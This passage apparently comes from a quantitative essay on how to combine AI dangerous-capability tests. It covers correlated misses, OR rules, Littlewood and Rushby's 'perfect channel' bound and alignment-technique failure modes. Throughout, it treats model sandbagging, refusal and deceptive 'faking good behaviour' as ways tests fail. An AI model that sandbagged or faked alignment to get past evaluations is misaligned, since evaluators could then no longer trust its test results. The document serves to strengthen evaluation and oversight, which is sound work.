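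Adding the three similar tests raises 116 more false alarms among 900 safe models and catches 0.3 more of the 100 dangerous ones if the tests' false alarms are independent. If their false alarms are correlated, adding them raises 32 more false alarms but still catches only 0.3 more dangerous models. Adding the unaffected test instead raises about 41 more false alarms and catches 7.6 more dangerous models.

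As in the earlier example, the three similar tests also make a cleared model slightly more likely to be dangerous. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an analysis of two successive checks that reached the same conclusion. If the second check misses the same bad items as the first, any good items it wrongly rejects raise the error rate among the items let through.

### Different causes of failure

A model that refuses dangerous requests or sandbags can fail both a biology quiz and a hacking exercise, even though their topics differ. In the formula for a hidden condition, the covariance is zero only if the condition leaves at least one of the two tests unimpaired, and choosing different topics doesn't ensure that. Two tests on the same topic can be more useful together than two on different topics if one still works when the other fails.

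The next table applies this to three kinds of test that an evaluator might add to an ordinary behavioural test, which gives the model tasks and grades its answers. The entries are rough judgements based on the evidence about elicitation and sandbagging.

| Cause of the first test's miss | Another behavioural test | A test after further training | A test of the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
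| Token budget too small | Same miss if the budget is the same | Same miss if the budget is the same | Probably unaffected |
| Refusals | Same miss | Mostly repaired | Probably unaffected |
| Sandbagging | Same miss if the model recognises both tests | Often repaired if the training resembles the test | Unclear |
| Faulty AI grader | Same miss if the grader is the same | Same miss if the grader is the same | Unaffected |

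The best evidence is for testing a model after further training, and it comes from the auditing game. But training can also teach a model something new, so some of the test's positives may come from models that lacked the ability before. Whether these count as false alarms depends on the threat. They may not if the threat is theft, because someone who steals a model can train it too.

Tests of internals look for signs in the model's internal activity that it is holding back or recognises a test. If the result is positive, the evaluator should treat the model as dangerous because its negative results can't be trusted. These tests don't require the model to finish a task, so a small token budget should matter less. They were unreliable in both the auditing game and the experiments by Donnelly and colleagues. A test with low sensitivity can still be worth adding, as with the 0.50 test, but only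 if it catches models that the other tests miss. Nobody has shown that internals tests do this on a realistic set of dangerous models.

An evaluator also needs to know how many models each cause affects. Suppose 9 of the 15 models in the blind spot sandbag and the other 6 need a larger token budget. Each addition below catches 80% of the blind-spot models whose problem it fixes and 80% of the models outside the blind spot.

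| Added to the two original tests | OR sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Test after further training, same budget | 0.921 |
| Test with a larger budget, no training | 0.897 |
| Both | 0.970 |

This assumes that each model has only one problem. If 3 of the 15 both sandbag and need the larger budget, neither addition catches them. A test that combined further training with the larger budget would catch 80% of these too. Fixing one cause per test is fine for diagnosis, but at least one test should fix every known cause at once.

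### One reviewer with nothing in common

Ghanem and Al-Bander make the stronger claim that one reviewer with no shared components can beat any number of reviewers with shared ones. An AI auditor's components include its underlying model, training data, tools and safeguards, and the computers it runs on.

Let γ (gamma) be the chance that something shared makes every reviewer miss a fault. If shared components cause such failures independently, with probabilities γ₁, γ₂ and so on, then

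γ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)…

For a set of AI evaluations, the list might contain the scaffold, the grader and the prompts. If each causes a joint miss 5% of the time, γ is 14.3%, and replacing one of them lowers it to 9.75%. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities, and add that the formula overestimates γ if two components fail through the same mechanism.

Reviewers that share the components together miss at least a fraction γ of faults, no matter how many there are. Two reviewers with nothing in common, and miss rates of p₁ and p₂, both miss a fraction p₁p₂ of faults if their misses are independent. Such a pair therefore misses fewer faults than any number of reviewers that share the components whenever p₁p₂ is less than γ. If both miss rates are 10%, this holds when γ exceeds 1%.

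The argument holds only if there are some faults that every reviewer of the shared type is certain to miss, and a correlation between reviewers can't establish that. Under the smoother beta model, the nine reviewers in the earlier example together miss 0.94% of faults, less than the 1% that two independent reviewers miss. But a high correlation can give a reviewer of a different type a practical advantage even without such faults. In the earlier beta-binomial example, 80 tests together still miss 4.3% of dangerous models, compared with 4% for two independent tests.

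The comparison also assumes that reviewers with no shared components miss faults independently, which Ghanem and Al-Bander call an ideal. Such reviewers may still find the same faults difficult. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's more realistic (though assumed) values, 4.91% of faults get past both a system and one auditor from a different vendor. That is still better than adding any number of auditors identical to the system, which leaves at least 9% of faults missed. It isn't better than a large panel drawn from different vendors, which could miss as few as 4.6% even under the blind-spot model.

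Anyone who reuses their formula for two correlated reviewers should check that it includes the square root:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

This is the earlier covariance formula, with miss rates in place of sensitivities and ρ for the ordinary correlation between misses. Two perfectly correlated reviewers who each miss 10% must miss the same 10%, and the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Without the square root, it would give 0.01 + 0.0081, or about 1.8%. At a correlation of 0.4375, the formula gives 4.94% with the root, which matches Ghanem and Al-Bander's own figure, and 1.35% without it.

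### A test that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The idea came from work on the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The protection system combines a primary system, which has about 100,000 lines of code, with a much simpler hard-wired secondary system. Either one can shut down the reactor, so together they form an OR rule. The primary system is too complex for anyone to claim that it has no faults, but that claim is at least plausible for the secondary system.

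Let p₁ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand for a shutdown. Let p₂ be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning it would fail on at least one demand. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume, as the worst case, that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Whether the simple channel is perfect does not vary between demands, so it gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this one. The probability that both fail is therefore at most p₁ × p₂.

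The bound needs no covariance term like the one in Littlewood and Miller's model, because p₂ is not a failure rate and perfection does not vary between demands.

The bound takes p₁ and p₂ as known, but an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, perhaps the engineers misunderstood what both channels were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby put such shared doubts into a separate probability, C, and assume that the system then certainly fails:

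C + (1 − C) × p₁ × p₂.

With p₁ at 1 in 1,000, p₂ at 1 in 100 and C at 1 in 100,000, the product of p₁ and p₂ is 1 in 100,000 and the total is about 2 in 100,000. Lowering p₁ and p₂ to 1 in 10,000 each would reduce the product to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000.

Suppose one test misses 20% of dangerous models and the evaluator is 70% confident that a second test never misses one. The chance that both tests miss a dangerous model is then at most 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. If there is also a 5% chance of a mistake common to both, such as a wrong idea of what makes a model dangerous, the bound rises to 10.7%.

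A behavioural test probably couldn't justify the 70%, since better elicitation might later turn a negative into a positive. A test of an easy skill that every dangerous model must have comes closer, but a model can fail that test by refusing or sandbagging. An evaluator could instead flag every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. No model can sandbag on that criterion, but it would flag many safe models, and a model trained with less might still be dangerous. Flagging every model without testing would be perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, but useless because it wouldn't separate dangerous models from safe ones.

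According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, engineers normally require a nearly complete understanding of a component's behaviour before they trust it this much, and such understanding is considered infeasible for AI. Even if a test is a short program that anyone could check, it is perfect only if no dangerous model can get past it, so the evaluator would have to understand the models as well as the program. Bloomfield and Rushby also conclude, in the 2025 revision, that testing alone cannot provide very high confidence.

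A long record of success would not establish perfection either. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, report that, under the most cautious assumptions, confidence in perfection need not rise even after an infinite number of successful trials. A channel with a tiny failure rate could produce the same record. They suggest claiming only that the channel is "quasi-perfect", with a failure rate below some small number ε (epsilon). If p₂ is now the probability that the channel falls short of this standard, the bound becomes

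p₁p₂ + ε(1 − p₂).

With ε at 1% and the earlier numbers, two tests together would miss at most 6.7% of dangerous models. This is a more realistic goal, but showing that a test's miss rate is below 1% would still require running it on about 300 known dangerous models and catching every one. Current evaluations are far from that. For now, Littlewood and Rushby's result is more useful as a standard for judging claims about a supposedly decisive test than as a way to calculate a joint miss rate.

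### Comparing the rules by cost

A second channel also adds false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby weigh these against misses by multiplying the rate of each error by the loss it causes and adding the results. An evaluator can compare rules in the same way, including intermediate rules that classify a model as dangerous if at least two, three or four of five tests are positive.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, each test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and false alarms are independent. One miss is as harmful as 100 false alarms. The next table gives the total harm, measured in false alarms, for three patterns of misses. In the last two patterns, the correlation between any two tests' misses is 0.706.

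| Positives required out of five | Independent misses | 15% blind spot | Beta-binomial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (OR rule) | 207 | 1,704 | 1,304 |
| 2 | 88 | 1,521 | 1,569 |
| 3 | 580 | 1,517 | 1,938 |
| 4 | 2,627 | 1,761 | 2,372 |
| 5 (AND rule) | 6,723 | 3,723 | 3,041 |

Each pattern has a different best rule. If misses are independent, requiring two positives is best, because the OR rule raises 204 false alarms and requiring a second positive removes all but 20 of them. With the blind spot, the tests catch nearly every dangerous model outside it and none inside, so requiring three positives misses very few additional models. In the beta-binomial pattern, 4.5% of dangerous models test positive exactly once, and only the OR rule catches these.

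Correlated misses can therefore favour the OR rule or count against it, depending on their pattern. If misses are independent, the OR rule has a lower expected loss than requiring two positives once a miss is more than about 290 times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold falls to about 41 in the beta-binomial pattern and rises to about 38,000 with the blind spot. The AND rule has the highest expected loss in every column.

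Correlated false alarms make the OR rule more attractive. If their correlation is 0.5 (again with a beta-binomial pattern), the OR rule raises 99 false alarms, compared with 204 when they are independent. The rule that requires two positives raises 58 instead of 20, since a model that sets off one test often sets off another. Requiring two positives therefore avoids only about 40 false alarms, compared with 183 when they are independent. If misses are independent, this smaller reduction is enough to make the OR rule the cheapest.

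An evaluator who knows the average accuracy and the pairwise correlation still can't tell which column of the table applies. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, proposes that an analyst who can't justify choosing one form of dependence calculate the range of outcomes over every form that fits the evidence. Applying this to the three patterns in the table favours the OR rule, which costs at most 187 more than the best rule for the same pattern. Requiring two positives can cost up to 266 more, and requiring three up to 635 more. This ranking depends on the assumed cost of a miss. Li and Hai prove that a higher cost never makes a more lenient rule optimal, so raising it can only move the choice towards the OR rule.

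Choosing better tests reduces the loss more than choosing a better rule does. With the blind spot, switching from the OR rule to the best alternative reduces the loss by 187. Two of these tests under an OR rule give a loss of about 1,617. Adding the unaffected test with a sensitivity of 0.50 lowers this to 893, and reducing the blind spot to 5% lowers it to 621.

### Whether the diversity is real

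Even if all of these calculations are correct, there are good reasons to doubt that evaluators can find a test with independent misses. Dung and Mai (2025) give some in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They examined seven alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave safely) and asked which of seven general conditions could make each one fail.

Three techniques that fit easily into current training share almost all their failure conditions. People rate a model's answers in the first, another AI rates them in the second, and a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the third. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail if AI abilities advance too far or too suddenly, if a model learns early in its training to fake good behaviour, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. They could also fail if judging a task is no easier than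 doing it, or if training on a narrow bad task causes much broader misbehaviour. A developer who used all three could therefore lose every layer of protection to any one of these five conditions.

Dung and Mai found that some other techniques fail in more varied ways. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge, which could expose a model that is faking good behaviour. Representation engineering, which finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, could fail against such a model but avoids most of debate's weaknesses. In their detailed discussion, the only weakness the two techniques share is that good behaviour may not carry over, although their closing summary doesn't list this weakness for representation engineering. They conclude that researchers should often prefer the less reliable of two techniques if its failures are less correlated with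 those of the techniques already in use. The weak test in the first table illustrates the same trade-off.

This analysis supports the sceptic about labels, but it can't settle how correlated AI evaluations are. Dung and Mai explicitly exclude safety evaluations, describe their work as exploratory, and rely on argument instead of measurements. Their table records only whether a condition could defeat a technique, but correlation also depends on how often the condition occurs and how badly it affects each technique. The analysis still gives reason for caution about tests of internals, because the condition most likely to defeat representation engineering, a model deceiving its trainers, is close to the sandbagging that such tests are supposed to reveal.

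Diversity may also shrink as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), another paper by Ghanem, cites research on many pairs of models which found that their errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. It also warns that when one kind of AI writes, defends and tests software, a single flaw can escape all three stages. An evaluator who chose graders from different companies last year shouldn't assume that their errors still differ as much.

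An evaluator can test the sceptic's doubt with fairly little work, because a new test only has to be tried on dangerous models that the existing tests miss. Suppose an evaluator has 20 independent model organisms that both original tests miss, and the new test catches 10. Its catch rate on such models is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 70%. If the joint miss rate of 15.3% is right, adding the new test to the OR rule gives a sensitivity between 0.89 and 0.95. If the new test catches none of the 20, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it catches fewer than 14% of such models, even if it looks very different from the original tests. The result applies only to the causes of failure that the organisms represent, so the 20 should include models that sandbag, models that refuse and models that need a larger budget, with results reported separately for each.
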